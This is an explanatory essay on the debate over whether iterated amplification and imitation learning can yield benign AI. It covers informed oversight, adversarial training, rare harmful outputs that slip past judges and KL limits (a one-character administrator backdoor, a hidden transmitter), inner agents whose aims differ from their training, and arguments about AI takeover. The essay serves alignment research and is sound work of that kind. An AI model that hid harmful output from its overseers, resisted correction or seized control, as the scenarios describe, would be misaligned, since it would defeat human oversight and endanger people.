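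This argument assumes that the system wants to follow its overseer. Christiano pointed out that a system which accepts correction only as a means to its own goals is fragile, because a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's turns the two into adversaries. Yudkowsky also worried that a principle which looks harmless in a weak system might lead to extreme behaviour once a more intelligent system reconsidered it. Christiano replied that he expected corrigibility to shape how a system reasons, rather than to be an explicit principle that the system could reinterpret. But he conceded that a system which learns corrigibility from examples may lose it in unfamiliar situations, just as it may lose anything else it has learned.

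### How the argument runs from round to round

Christiano, in *Iterated Amplification*, a collection of his posts, presents the scheme as a general outline into which designers can put different methods for learning rewards, amplifying and making models robust. The argument that every model it produces will be benign is an induction. If the first model is benign, and each round keeps that property, then all later models have it too. In the notation used for the loop, it has four steps:

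1. H is benign, and so is A[0]. A model that has learned nothing gives nonsense, which isn't aimed at anything.
2. If H and A[n] are benign, then the team Amplify(H, A[n]) is benign.
3. If the team is benign, then A[n+1], the model trained on its work, is benign.
4. So A[1], A[2] and every later model are benign.

Yudkowsky objected to the second step. He argued that if nobody in a large team of trustworthy people understands the work as a whole, their goodness has no effect on what the team does. Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, and that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without knowing it. But he said that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures", and he hoped to make the team more capable without adding any such pressure. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how well hard thinking divides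 into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

The third step deals with poor copies. Christiano said that the imitations would "mess up all over the place" and might not even be competent. He wanted an arrangement in which "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". If the team is not pursuing anything harmful, and training can be checked well enough to ensure that it doesn't introduce harmful aims, then a model that copies the team badly is only a weak assistant.

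Weak assistants still have to become strong ones for the scheme to be useful. Christiano expected each distilled model to be weaker than the team it learned from, with its abilities limited by both the team and the learning algorithm. Amplification has to more than make up for that loss. If it fails to do so in any round, the models stop improving, however benign they are.

The cost also has to stay low enough that developers don't choose an unsafe method instead. In 2017 Christiano gave example figures he would be happy with. Learning the reward and making the model robust would add 10% to the cost of training. The team would cost 1,000 times as much to run as the model, but training would use it only once for every 10,000 runs of the model, which would add another 10%.

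Small risks can also grow from round to round. Suppose each distillation adds a one-in-a-million chance of giving a malign answer to a given question, and one malign answer is enough to corrupt a team's result. With three helpers per team, the chance could rise to about four in a million in the second round and to nearly 3% by the tenth. Christiano recognised that errors might increase exponentially like this, and he proposed requiring the team to be more reliable than its members, for example by having them vote.

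When Christiano published the induction in March 2017, he said that nobody had formalized its claims and that a complete formal version might not be possible. He thought the chance was perhaps as high as 50% that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign systems as capable as the best alternatives. His largest technical doubt was whether developers could make models robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general.

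### Informed oversight

In the 2018 exchange, Christiano said he had to solve two problems for the third step, informed oversight and reliability. Informed oversight means telling when a model has chosen an action for a harmful purpose. Reliability means making sure the model never does this, even in situations that training didn't include. He called both problems hard, and said that a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him he was "doomed".

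*Informed oversight*, also on Arbital, states the first problem formally. A strong agent B supervises a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y), which should reflect U(y), how good y really is by B's standards. If A can't predict whether B will overrate or underrate y, A does best by trying to produce good work. But if A knows something about y that B doesn't, it may be able to earn a higher reward by exploiting B's mistakes.

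This can happen even if B is much smarter than A. Suppose B asks A for a fresh estimate of what a tunnel will cost, and A copies the figure from an old project and rewrites the explanation around it. A knows where the figure came from, but B might have to search every old project in the archive to find out, even though B could easily have made a better estimate itself.

Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to see inside the model. One idea was to train a second system to explain the model's outputs. It would share the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that both had the same information. In iterated amplification, the overseer would be the amplified team, which should be more capable than the model it trains because the model is only a compressed version of the team. The team could use many copies of the previous model to examine different parts of the new model's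 reasoning.

A team of copies of the previous model can be trusted to help inspect the next one only if the earlier steps of the induction have kept the previous model benign. Otherwise, the inspectors share whatever is wrong with that model. Training by imitation needs oversight, as training by reward does, because a model trained to copy could also develop harmful reasoning that doesn't show in its ordinary answers.

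### Preparing for the worst case

An overseer can judge only the situations it sees. For situations it doesn't see, Christiano looked to three families of techniques, which he surveyed in February 2018. He wrote as an outsider to these fields, and he called the difficulty of worst-case guarantees one of the most likely reasons that systems built with ordinary machine learning might be impossible to align.

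Adversarial training uses an attacker to look for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, then trains the model on whatever the attacker finds. Each failure may be harder to find than the last. In Christiano's illustration, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so the twentieth would take about 12 days and the thirtieth about 34 years, though such failures might turn up much sooner in the outside world. He suggested making failures easier for the attacker to find, for example by letting it change some of the model's internal computation directly, or by amplifying the attacker as well.

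Verification tries to prove that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is extremely difficult for a large network, and nobody has a precise definition of bad behaviour. Christiano hoped that a slow, trusted model of the overseer could serve as the definition. If researchers could verify the first such model, they could use it to verify the next, and so on through the rounds. This again requires a trustworthy first copy of H, but he thought that copy might only need to handle a narrow range of questions, or that the process might start from a simple set of reasoning rules instead of a human.

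The third family is transparency, which means looking inside a model to see how it reaches its outputs. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans always solve what they are given. Looking inside the humans' heads might reveal that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape.

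Christiano thought transparency was more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure requires intelligence, and training makes a model intelligent only by exercising it on training data. So the machinery behind a malign failure must have been active during training, where an inspector could find it. A benign failure needs no such machinery and could come from anywhere. But he warned against simply fixing each problem inspectors find and retraining, since many rounds of this might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't.

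This is Christiano's strongest reason for thinking that poor copies could be safe even while exact ones remain infeasible. Inspectors would only need to find the differences between the model and H that involve competent pursuit of a harmful goal. But the argument assumes that inspectors can tell harmful machinery from the useful reasoning the model needs, and the same planning ability can serve either purpose.

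### What researchers have done since

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, develops his idea of making the attacker's job easier. It adopts his two conditions for a standard of "acceptable" behaviour. A model that always meets the standard and performs well on average should be enough to satisfy the developers, and requiring the standard should not make training much harder. The attacker may also describe a situation in which the model would fail, instead of having to produce the exact input. This would help with a model that misbehaves only on inputs an attacker today might be unable to write, such as a convincing news report from ten years in the future.

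*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested ordinary adversarial training on a classifier built to block any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors, some of them helped by a special tool, searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards the contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The method clearly helped, but contractors could still find a failure in under an hour, which is far from a worst-case guarantee. The experiment also dealt with oversights in a simple filter, so it provides little evidence about models that hide what they are doing.

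*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, examines what such weaknesses would mean for alignment schemes. Many schemes use one AI system to help supervise another. The supervised system is more likely to exploit the helper's flaws if it is rewarded for the helper's approval or understands its own situation. Iterated amplification fares comparatively well because its designers may be able to steer optimization away from inputs that could fool a helper. This favours the imitation version of the scheme, which puts less optimization pressure on the copies than training by reward does.

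Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, have worked on a more demanding form of transparency. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes attempts to estimate how a model will behave from its internal mechanism, without relying on samples of its output, because a deceptive model could behave perfectly on every sample anyone checks. The researchers apply the same rule to parts of the model and to any complicated object derived from it, so they don't count a hundred good samples from a component as proof of how it behaves on average. If the method worked for large models, it would address the situations that adversarial training misses.

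None of this work shows that distillation keeps a model benign, which the induction requires in every round. The 2022 experiment made failures rarer without eliminating them, and the other three pieces analyse the problem or propose ways to address it. Christiano's reply therefore still depends on solving the two problems he named in 2018.

Some researchers have kept Christiano's goal but given up on iterated amplification. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) calls it a dead end because its author doubts the algorithms would ever be powerful enough. But the author still sees promise in Christiano's idea of an agent that judges each plan by whether its human supervisor, as that person is now, would approve. Such an agent would reject a plan to brainwash the supervisor, even if the supervisor would be delighted with it afterwards.

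The author describes two obstacles. First, the supervisor may not understand plans that involve new science, and so can't judge them. Second, an agent might consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for a real person to review, so a learned substitute would have to judge them. The author asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's, but has no answer yet.

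## The case that an inexact copy is not a safe copy

Yudkowsky had told Christiano before 2018 that perfect imitation would take a lot of resources, and had gathered from the reply that Christiano would accept imperfect imitation. He thought this made it very important to know how quickly the safety of an exact copy disappears as the copy becomes less exact. Christiano had already conceded on Arbital that an imperfect mimic's behavior depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach.

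Yudkowsky's answer was that it depends on what makes a copy "near" to the original, and he considered three possibilities.

### Three ways to be near

One way a copy can be close to H is for its output to differ very little from H's, but such a copy can still be unsafe. If each answer is written as a list of numbers, one per character, the Euclidean distance between them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose H writes a 20,000-character program in C, and one line checks whether the user is an administrator. In C, two equals signs compare two values, while a single one overwrites the first value with the second. If the copy replaces one of the two signs in that line with a space, everyone who logs in becomes an administrator, even though the other 19,999 characters are the same.

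A copy that changed one character at random would hit one of those two signs about once in 10,000 programs, but a system that chose the character to create a way in would hit one every time. This is why Yudkowsky expected to lose the protection against hidden extras "pretty damn fast against smart adversarial perturbations". A small distance excludes answers that look nothing like H's and makes accidental harm rare, but it gives little protection against a change chosen for its effect.

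His second case was a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano but is 5 IQ points dumber. Its output could be very different from Christiano's. Asked for a cube solver, it might choose a different method and write a program that shares hardly a line with his. Yet Yudkowsky thought this copy would give a pretty good guarantee against a hidden transmitter, because being slightly less clever doesn't give anyone a reason to hide one. The copy would still write more bugs and miss some good ideas.

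This is the kind of poor copy Christiano hoped for. But Yudkowsky's guarantee holds only if lower intelligence is the sole difference and the developers know this for sure. They can't learn this from the log loss, because it is a single number, and a slightly less intelligent copy can have the same loss as an intelligent but occasionally treacherous one.

A duller copy may also not be intelligent enough to be useful. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many of them worked together. In a comment summarizing the exchange, a reader named Eli wrote that inexact copies either aren't very intelligent or may be doing all kinds of unsafe things while they imitate.

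In the third case, human judges can't tell the copy from a person. Yudkowsky said the guarantee then goes "completely out the window", because the copy can still do anything a judge would miss, such as produce a program with a well-hidden transmitter. For the same reason, he didn't think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by inspecting its output.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue the opposite in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person. In their view, training a model to be indistinguishable from humans pushes it toward a safe target.

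Yudkowsky imagines a judge who reads an answer and looks for signs of a machine, while Cohen and Hutter count everything the imitator causes, including a takeover that nobody could overlook. Training compares answers, usually before anyone has acted on them, so it usually can't take a later takeover into account. But training on log loss is stricter than a human judge in one respect, because it compares the model with what H actually wrote. Any probability the model gives to a program with a transmitter is taken from the programs H does write. This raises the loss even if no judge could find the transmitter, though only slightly when the harmful answer is rare.

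### One harmful answer in a million

Suppose H never gives a harmful answer and never makes a typing error. One copy matches H, except that one answer in a million is harmful. Another copy is harmless but adds a typing error to one answer in ten.

| | Copy with rare harmful answers | Copy with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that differ from H's | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| Extra log loss per answer | 0.0000014 bits | 0.15 bits |
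| Harmful answers in a billion calls | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Typing errors in a billion calls | 0 | about 100 million |

By both measures, the harmless copy is about 100,000 times further from H. A developer who chose the copy with the lower loss would get the one that gives 1,000 harmful answers. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is infinite for both copies, so it can't distinguish them either.

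Testing would probably miss the problem too. A developer who checks 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, and would have to check about three million for a 95% chance. Even then, the developer has to recognize the answer as harmful, which could be difficult if it is a program that works perfectly.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty with scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method estimates the probability that each test query will produce a given unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities in the sample rise predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can forecast the worst cases in a much larger set. For behaviours such as helping with dangerous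 chemical synthesis, the forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers another efficient way to estimate how often a model produces harmful output.

Methods like these could reveal that the copy with fewer errors is the dangerous one. But they estimate how often a model does something its developers have thought to look for, so they don't cover the hidden extras that worried Yudkowsky.

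A rare fault can also become common if developers later train the copy by reward. A popular safeguard is to keep the new model's KL divergence from a trusted base policy small. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe. If the base policy were H, the protection would be very strong, because any chance of doing something H never does makes the divergence infinite. But if the base policy is the copy that gives one harmful answer in a million, a limit of 0.1 bits per answer allows the new model to give harmful answers nearly 1% of the time, over 8,000 times as often as the copy, if that earns more reward. This limit is smaller than the divergence caused by the harmless typing errors.

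Christiano's idea of having copies vote works well if their errors are independent. If three copies each give a harmful answer once in a million questions, the chance that at least two do so on the same question is about three in a trillion. In a billion votes, a harmful majority would probably never occur. But copies of one model share their weights, so a question that triggers a harmful answer from one copy may trigger one from all three. If that always happens, a billion votes would still produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

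### Copies of teams of copies

Yudkowsky used D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows, and a D-imitation is a copy with that much imperfection. A DD-imitation is a D-imitation of an amplified team whose members are D-imitations. In the transit example, A[1] is a D-imitation of H, and A[2] is a DD-imitation.

He said he would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

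1. Developers can build AIs powerful enough to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds of copy reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the imperfection.
3. D-imitations working together are clever enough to carry out a "pivotal act", meaning something big enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, and their good intentions govern what the whole team does. DD-imitations keep this property.
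4. Developers can trust one very powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or they can get faithful copies out of many AIs that they mostly distrust. In the latter case, the method must need few samples of human behaviour and slow the system down by a factor closer to 20 than to a million.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone who had a way to trust a single AI wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. Christiano was even stricter about speed, thinking that a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the scheme. Yudkowsky expected that the scheme would never get started, would fail because its AIs were too weak to imitate humans, or would kill everyone because its AIs were strong enough to imitate them.

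The second condition is harder to meet for DD-imitations, partly because the person inside a team is in a strange situation. A[1] can learn from H answering ordinary questions. In a later round, a copy of H might spend its whole day comparing the drainage of two tunnels for an asker it knows nothing about. It would be one of thousands of copies, none of which can see the full plan.

Success on ordinary questions is little evidence of safety in such situations. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that training for acceptable behaviour on average gives a fairly weak guarantee, which no longer holds when a model receives different kinds of input from those in training. H might not be safe in these situations either. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people, and so imitations of them, may behave dangerously in extreme or unusual circumstances.

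Yudkowsky (2015) had raised a similar problem with an earlier idea of Christiano's, which was to start with an AI that works well when a person gives it commands, and then replace the person with predictions of those commands. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine ten barrels that only the human can look into. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The human can see that this is an obvious and bad mistake, but the prediction was reasonable given only the first nine answers. An unfamiliar situation can therefore produce a serious error even when the learning has no fault.

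In another of his examples, a person would say something important at least once in a hundred rounds. Suppose H calls a halt exactly once in every hundred rounds, at a moment that is hard to foresee. A predictor that always gives the most likely reply is right in 99 rounds and never calls a halt. Another predictor might call a halt with a probability of 1% in each round, independently of the others. Its rounds match H's perfectly when taken one at a time, but in 37% of hundred-round runs it never calls a halt.

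Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that if nobody has called a halt by the hundredth round, a good predictor should be almost certain that H will call one now. He agreed that failing to predict the halt would then be a big error, but thought an AI with only partial knowledge of H might well make it. There may also be no final round, only a slow decline over a million rounds. He suspected this was one of their central disagreements. He believed that enough minor-seeming flaws add up to "automatic death", as a faulty seal can destroy a space shuttle, and thought Christiano felt this less strongly.

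Iterated amplification has a partial answer, because a real H works with the new model in each round and can show what H does in the new situation. Christiano later said that developers would keep training a system on the odd inputs it actually generates. This would solve the barrels problem, provided someone shows the AI the right answer before its mistake does permanent damage. But in the version he and his colleagues built, the model learned mostly from the human predictor, which is itself a copy of H.

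Judging the copies also gets harder with each round. A person might notice a strange step in one answer by A[1], but later answers condense the work of whole teams. If the standard is that a human judge finds nothing wrong, it weakens as the work gets more complicated. Christiano's informed oversight is meant to solve this, but it depends on the earlier copies being benign.

### The exchange about Bob

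The argument resumed three years later, when Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) described how ordinary machine learning might produce safe AI. In the comments, a reader named Edouard Harris tried to restate the disagreement using a hypothetical man called Bob, who is intelligent and wants the best for humanity. If someone could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he could spend a million years of thinking in one year to find a pivotal act. Nobody can copy a brain, so developers would instead train a model to respond as Bob does, and speed that up.

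Harris guessed that Yudkowsky's main objection would be the difficulty of finding a Bob everyone could trust. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was making a faithful copy of Bob. He said nobody would have one fit for the work of an army of Bobs until many years after the world had otherwise ended. Developers would have imperfect Bobs before then, and he predicted these would "kill you" if scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

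At the scale of the earlier example, even a rare error would occur many times. If Bob answered one question a minute for a million years, he would give about 526 billion answers. A copy that gave one harmful answer in a million would give about 526,000 of them. Not all would be catastrophic, but the final plan would depend on a great many of these answers.

Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky's reply to Harris as an objection to straightforward imitative amplification. If developers know only that a model behaves similarly to Bob, he wrote, it is "clearly not a safe model to amplify", and training it may already be unsafe. He thought such a model would probably have an objective of its own that happened to produce behaviour like Bob's. But he didn't think the objection applied to his own proposal to look for a natural kind of agent that imitates safely.

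This was a significant concession, since Hubinger had previously analysed the imitation version of the scheme as the one whose results are easiest to understand. He still thought amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe. Like Yudkowsky, he thought the danger came from the differences between Bob and the model, but he was more hopeful that developers could eliminate them.

Harris then tried again, taking Yudkowsky to mean that copying errors were the biggest risk, even if they were random and unplanned, and that anyone able to make them rare enough would already have built a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky called this "closer". He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a perfect simulation of Bob, but he expected schemes of this kind to fail long before that.

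Another commenter, johnswentworth, said that for a copy to be at least as safe as the people it imitates, it has to imitate them correctly and they have to be working as they normally would. He thought the argument became riskier to rely on if either condition was relaxed. Iterated amplification relaxes both, because its copies are imperfect and the people they imitate work on fragments of a problem.

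### Whether a benign model has to resemble a human

By this point, both men agreed that a low average error doesn't make a copy safe. They still disagreed about whether developers could make a copy benign without making it very close to H.

Christiano thought an inexact copy could still be safe because avoiding catastrophe may be much easier than matching a person. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he said he was looking for a model that never fails so badly that people can't recover, and that such a model could leave an extremely wide safety margin. In the transit example, a copy has to learn thousands of small judgments about cost and convenience to match H, but to be harmless it only has to stay far from any answer that would sabotage its own training or take control from its users. He hoped that leaving this margin would not make the task much harder, and that developers could find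 a way to train for it.

Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce such a clean boundary. He expected a trained network to do mostly what its developers wanted, with "weird squiggles" that only unusual inputs would reveal. His evidence was adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to people but make a network give a wildly wrong answer. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would eliminate the squiggles, and he expected a powerful system to run into them because it would generate so many strange inputs itself. Christiano guessed that a network with enough capacity and data would learn to handle even adversarial examples. He thought the harder problem was preventing failures that are unacceptable even once.

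Someone else in the same discussion questioned whether a safety margin makes sense for large tasks. If people use an AI to help prevent nuclear war, the AI can't learn to avoid catastrophe separately from the rest of the job, because avoiding catastrophe depends on all of its reasoning, and many small decisions could be wrong in the same way.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about corrigibility. Christiano expected it to repair itself when it was only roughly right, but Yudkowsky thought deferring to someone else was an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared it to a superintelligence that firmly believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17) and reasons well about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but he thought training on examples would be very unlikely to produce it, since the more intelligent a system becomes, the more its other reasoning works against the odd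 belief. If deference is like this, a copy that gets it slightly wrong will drift further from it as it becomes more capable.

A reader who had debated this with Christiano described a thought experiment they had used, about whether humans trying their hardest could safely help aliens with a pivotal act. The reader at first doubted it, because the humans would have to learn a huge number of details about alien life to avoid every possible disaster. The reader later came to think they could, since there are not many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and they are fairly easy to recognize. The humans would be useful and safe even though they were poor copies of the aliens. But the thought experiment assumes that the assistants sincerely want to help, and the dispute is about whether training can produce that.

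Resemblance may also matter because it makes an AI's behavior easier to predict. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about AI with motives unlike ours, but it accepts that people find such motives harder to predict in unfamiliar cases. A developer can at least guess what a near-copy of H would do in a new situation by asking what H would do.

Neither man had a proof. Christiano thought a working alignment method had more than a one-in-three chance of continuing to work as AI improved, and he thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it wouldn't. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later defence of MIRI's confidence, attributes it to technical intuitions that MIRI's researchers developed in their own work, and acknowledges that this is a lot to ask readers to accept.

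## Whether a learned imitator contains an agent with aims of its own

Suppose H compares two transit designs and recommends the bridge, and a model trained on H's work recommends it too. The model may have learned to weigh costs and crowds roughly as H does, so that its planning copies H's. Or it may contain a process with some other aim, which works out what H would say and gives that answer because doing so serves that aim. Both kinds of model would give the same answers to ordinary questions.

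In a 2022 discussion of Yudkowsky's views, Christiano distinguished models that optimize because they imitate someone who optimizes from models that optimize in order to imitate. He expected most real models to be messier than either description, but thought the arguments about imitation depended on which one fits better.

A mesa-optimizer, or inner agent, is a goal-pursuing process that training has produced inside a model, and its goal may differ from the training objective. Christiano distinguishes a model that copies H's planning from an inner agent that optimizes in order to imitate H. A model that copies H's planning takes its aims from H, as long as it copies well. The inner agent could have any aim that good imitation happened to serve during training, and it may stop imitating once something else serves that aim better. One reader thought the distinction was needlessly confusing,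 since a model that imitates an optimizer is also an optimizer, but the two kinds of optimizer get their aims from different places.

### The actress

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky stressed that these models are trained to predict human errors, which is different from making them. Suppose H often swaps digits and writes that 47 × 86 is 4,024. A predictor that can compute the true product, 4,042, and has learned H's habit can predict this error. When asked to play H, it resembles the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison, who performs her character's errors without sharing them. He was writing about intelligence, but the comparison also applies to aims, because what the predictor writes as H reveals little about any aims of its own.

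A model could also produce the slip by learning H's careless way of copying digits, without ever computing the right answer. Yudkowsky doubted that prediction usually works like this. He wrote that when you predict how a flint handaxe will chip, your thinking mostly doesn't work the way flint does. He thought predicting text was different from being human, and harder, so he would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way people do.

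The flint example favours his side because a mind has so little in common with a stone, whereas one person often predicts another by imagining being in the same position. A reader of the post also noted that the argument shows that the training task is prediction, but the title is about what the trained model is.

Scott Alexander explains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* why a system's training objective can differ from how the system works inside. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet somebody working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Anthropic researchers studied how the company's language model, Claude, predicts line breaks and found that it compares positions by rotating helical shapes in a six-dimensional space. This looks like neither a person counting letters nor an agent scheming to lower its log loss. We therefore can't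 tell from the training objective alone whether a model contains an agent with aims of its own.

In "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky draws a warning from the same history. Item 16 points out that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, although evolution optimized them for it. He concludes that training hard on an exact objective doesn't produce a system that has that objective as its own goal. An inner agent that imitated H perfectly throughout training might therefore have a goal other than imitation.

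Item 32 applies this thinking to copies of people. Yudkowsky writes that words only trace our real thoughts, and that nobody can put the rest of human thinking into a dataset. He considers it hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on human words, unless the system is "powerful enough to contain inner intelligences figuring out the humans", at which point it no longer really works as imitated human thought. If he is right, a copy of H is either too weak to be useful or contains something else that does the thinking.

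Christiano was less sure, writing in 2022 that progress in language models had made it perhaps as likely as not that AI trained to imitate human thought would be competitive when AI began to transform the world. He also disputed that superhuman results require an inner agent with its own aims. A fast imitation of an ordinary person is already superhuman in some respects, as is an imitation of a person with good tools or a system that uses a human-level imitation to make plans.

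### Planning without the human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that a flexible model which favours simple explanations should come to approximate the process behind human decisions. That process involves planning, so the model will learn to plan, but probably not in exactly the right way. Even if H looks only a year ahead and stops when a transit plan is good enough, the model might infer a planner that looks ahead forever and can never have enough of what it wants. Such a planner could have reasons to gather resources or avoid correction that H never had.

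Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered and conceded that a slightly wrong copy might be harmless. Cohen first thought he meant that the model would plan like a human toward slightly inhuman goals, and didn't think this would end in catastrophe. Krueger explained that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe than human planning with all its shortcuts. Cohen answered that the evidence would immediately rule out such a planner, because it would take over the world to pursue most goals, which the people in the data don't do.

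Simplicity and evidence can favor different hypotheses. Suppose it takes 1,000 extra bits to describe H's limits, and the learner halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every extra bit. The unlimited planner begins with an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Now suppose that, on a typical decision, the unlimited planner gives H's actual choice half the probability that the human-like planner does. Each decision halves the advantage. After 1,000 decisions the two hypotheses have equal weight, and after 1,020 the human-like planner is ahead by about a million to one. Real training sets contain far more than 1,020 decisions, so Cohen seems right about where the learning ends up. But decisions on which both planners would make the same choice don't help distinguish them, however many there are.

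Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument but was still deciding how conclusive it was. He had in mind a neural network, which may learn through sudden insights rather than by steadily reweighing hypotheses. It might first learn to plan in general and only later add human heuristics and restrictions. There would be a dangerous period in between, when the model plans but does not yet plan like a person.

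This danger depends on how capable the model is during training and on what it can affect. A model that is still learning to predict old transcripts has little opportunity to act on a plan. Christiano and colleagues' version of iterated amplification is more exposed because the half-trained model helps answer the questions it will learn from next.

A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that a judge could catch the mistake. If the imitator seized control of the laboratory with weapons, even a simple judge could tell that H wouldn't do that. To catch subtler methods, the judge would need to see the imitator's internal states and be at least as capable as the imitator. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal judge in time, and that he was describing a practical problem for systems built in the coming decades.

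### When a brain is one hypothesis among many

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, answered Christiano's 2022 comments with an argument about realizability, the assumption that the true process behind the data is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. A network too small to contain the equivalent of H's brain doesn't satisfy this assumption. Kosoy thought networks were gradually approaching the necessary size, but that a learner which favours simple hypotheses would then give the correct one an extremely low starting weight, because a brain takes so long to describe.

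For a learner that updates by Bayes' rule, the price of a low starting weight w has a simple limit:

total extra log loss ≤ log₂(1/w)

This limit covers all the learner's predictions, however many it makes, compared with predicting from the true process itself. Because the total is finite, the average error must eventually shrink toward zero. Suppose, though, that the description of H's brain takes a billion bits, so that w is 2 to the power of minus one billion. The limit is then a billion bits. A copy that gives one harmful answer in a million loses only about 0.0000014 bits per answer, so it could give roughly 700 trillion answers before reaching the limit. The formula allows this outcome, though it doesn't predict it.

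Kosoy expected the best hypothesis to be an agent that reasons better than the learner that found it and infers what H would do from the wider context. Such inference is possible because human brains are complicated but not random, so somebody who understood evolution and the rest of the world could work out a good deal about them. Kosoy expected this hypothesis to be more compact than the two alternatives and to beat both. One is a plain description of a brain. The other is a model that simulates the whole world to find H inside it, which would need too much computing power and extra rules to say which part of the world the data comes from.

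She thought this hypothesis would have to be an agent because, in her theory of rational agents, reasoning at that level can't be entirely separated from acting. Readers who don't share her theory have least reason to accept this step. Another reader restated the argument with a milder example. People use several styles of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and visual memory. Searching for the style that best fits the current question may be simpler for a model than learning the history that explains why people choose it. The search would be optimization used to help imitation, but it hardly amounts to an agent with plans for the world.

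Others in the discussion doubted that neural networks favour short descriptions so strongly, because many hypotheses with short descriptions take a very long time to run, and a network can't contain those. Kosoy replied that the agent would probably add little to the enormous amount of computation already needed to emulate a brain, so only an extreme penalty on slowness would exclude it, and a penalty that extreme might make useful learning impossible. Another participant supported her, saying that ordinary training barely favours faster solutions once a solution fits inside the network.

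Kosoy expected the change to come before an AI could do any task that requires working out facts about human brains from the wider world. She couldn't translate this into a specific milestone, and thought it very plausible that the language models of the time hadn't reached that point. Her argument therefore gives a reason to expect inner agents eventually, but no way to tell from a model's abilities whether it already has one.

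### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter think all such stories have gaps. They put the burden of proof on their opponents, because a system that took control of humanity and let it die out would be very unlike any person. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody has ever been able to take control, so we can't tell from history what people would do if they could. A defender of the paper replied that most people lose interest in more wealth well before they could dominate the world, and that a good imitator would too. The critic thought more than a tenth of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Both expected very few people to want human extinction. Imitating people therefore seems to offer more protection against extinction than against a seizure of power.

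Cohen and Hutter then reconstruct six arguments for the danger and try to refute them. According to one, which they trace to Yudkowsky in 2008, a system must choose what to think about in order to predict a person very well, and it chooses with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control of the world's resources, so the part of the system that directs attention will try to gain that control.

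Their answer concerns what this inner agent would believe about its own actions. It could believe that its choices affect only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out, or that they affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. The narrower belief is simpler and fits everything the agent has experienced, because engineers design computers so that their calculations have no side effects. The agent has no need to consider what happens after the prediction, since whether it achieves its goal is already settled by then.

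An obvious objection is that the agent must know a great deal about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that knowledge of the world covers only what the agent actually does. To choose between actions, it must also estimate what would happen if it did something else. For that, its model needs an extra link between each possible choice and the state of a particular machine, and nothing in its experience gives it a reason to add one.

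This reply is persuasive for a system that only predicts what comes next in a fixed record, but it fails when the system can see the consequences of its outputs. If a model in training writes a program, runs it and reads the result, its choices change the outside world before the episode ends, and the broader belief becomes useful.

Yudkowsky made another argument in 2023. People reason from ends to means, so if an imitator can simulate this, the ability exists somewhere inside it, and the part that has it may notice that controlling people is the best means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter first reply that people plan a bit lazily, and that predicting them doesn't require the kind of planning that would use every available resource.

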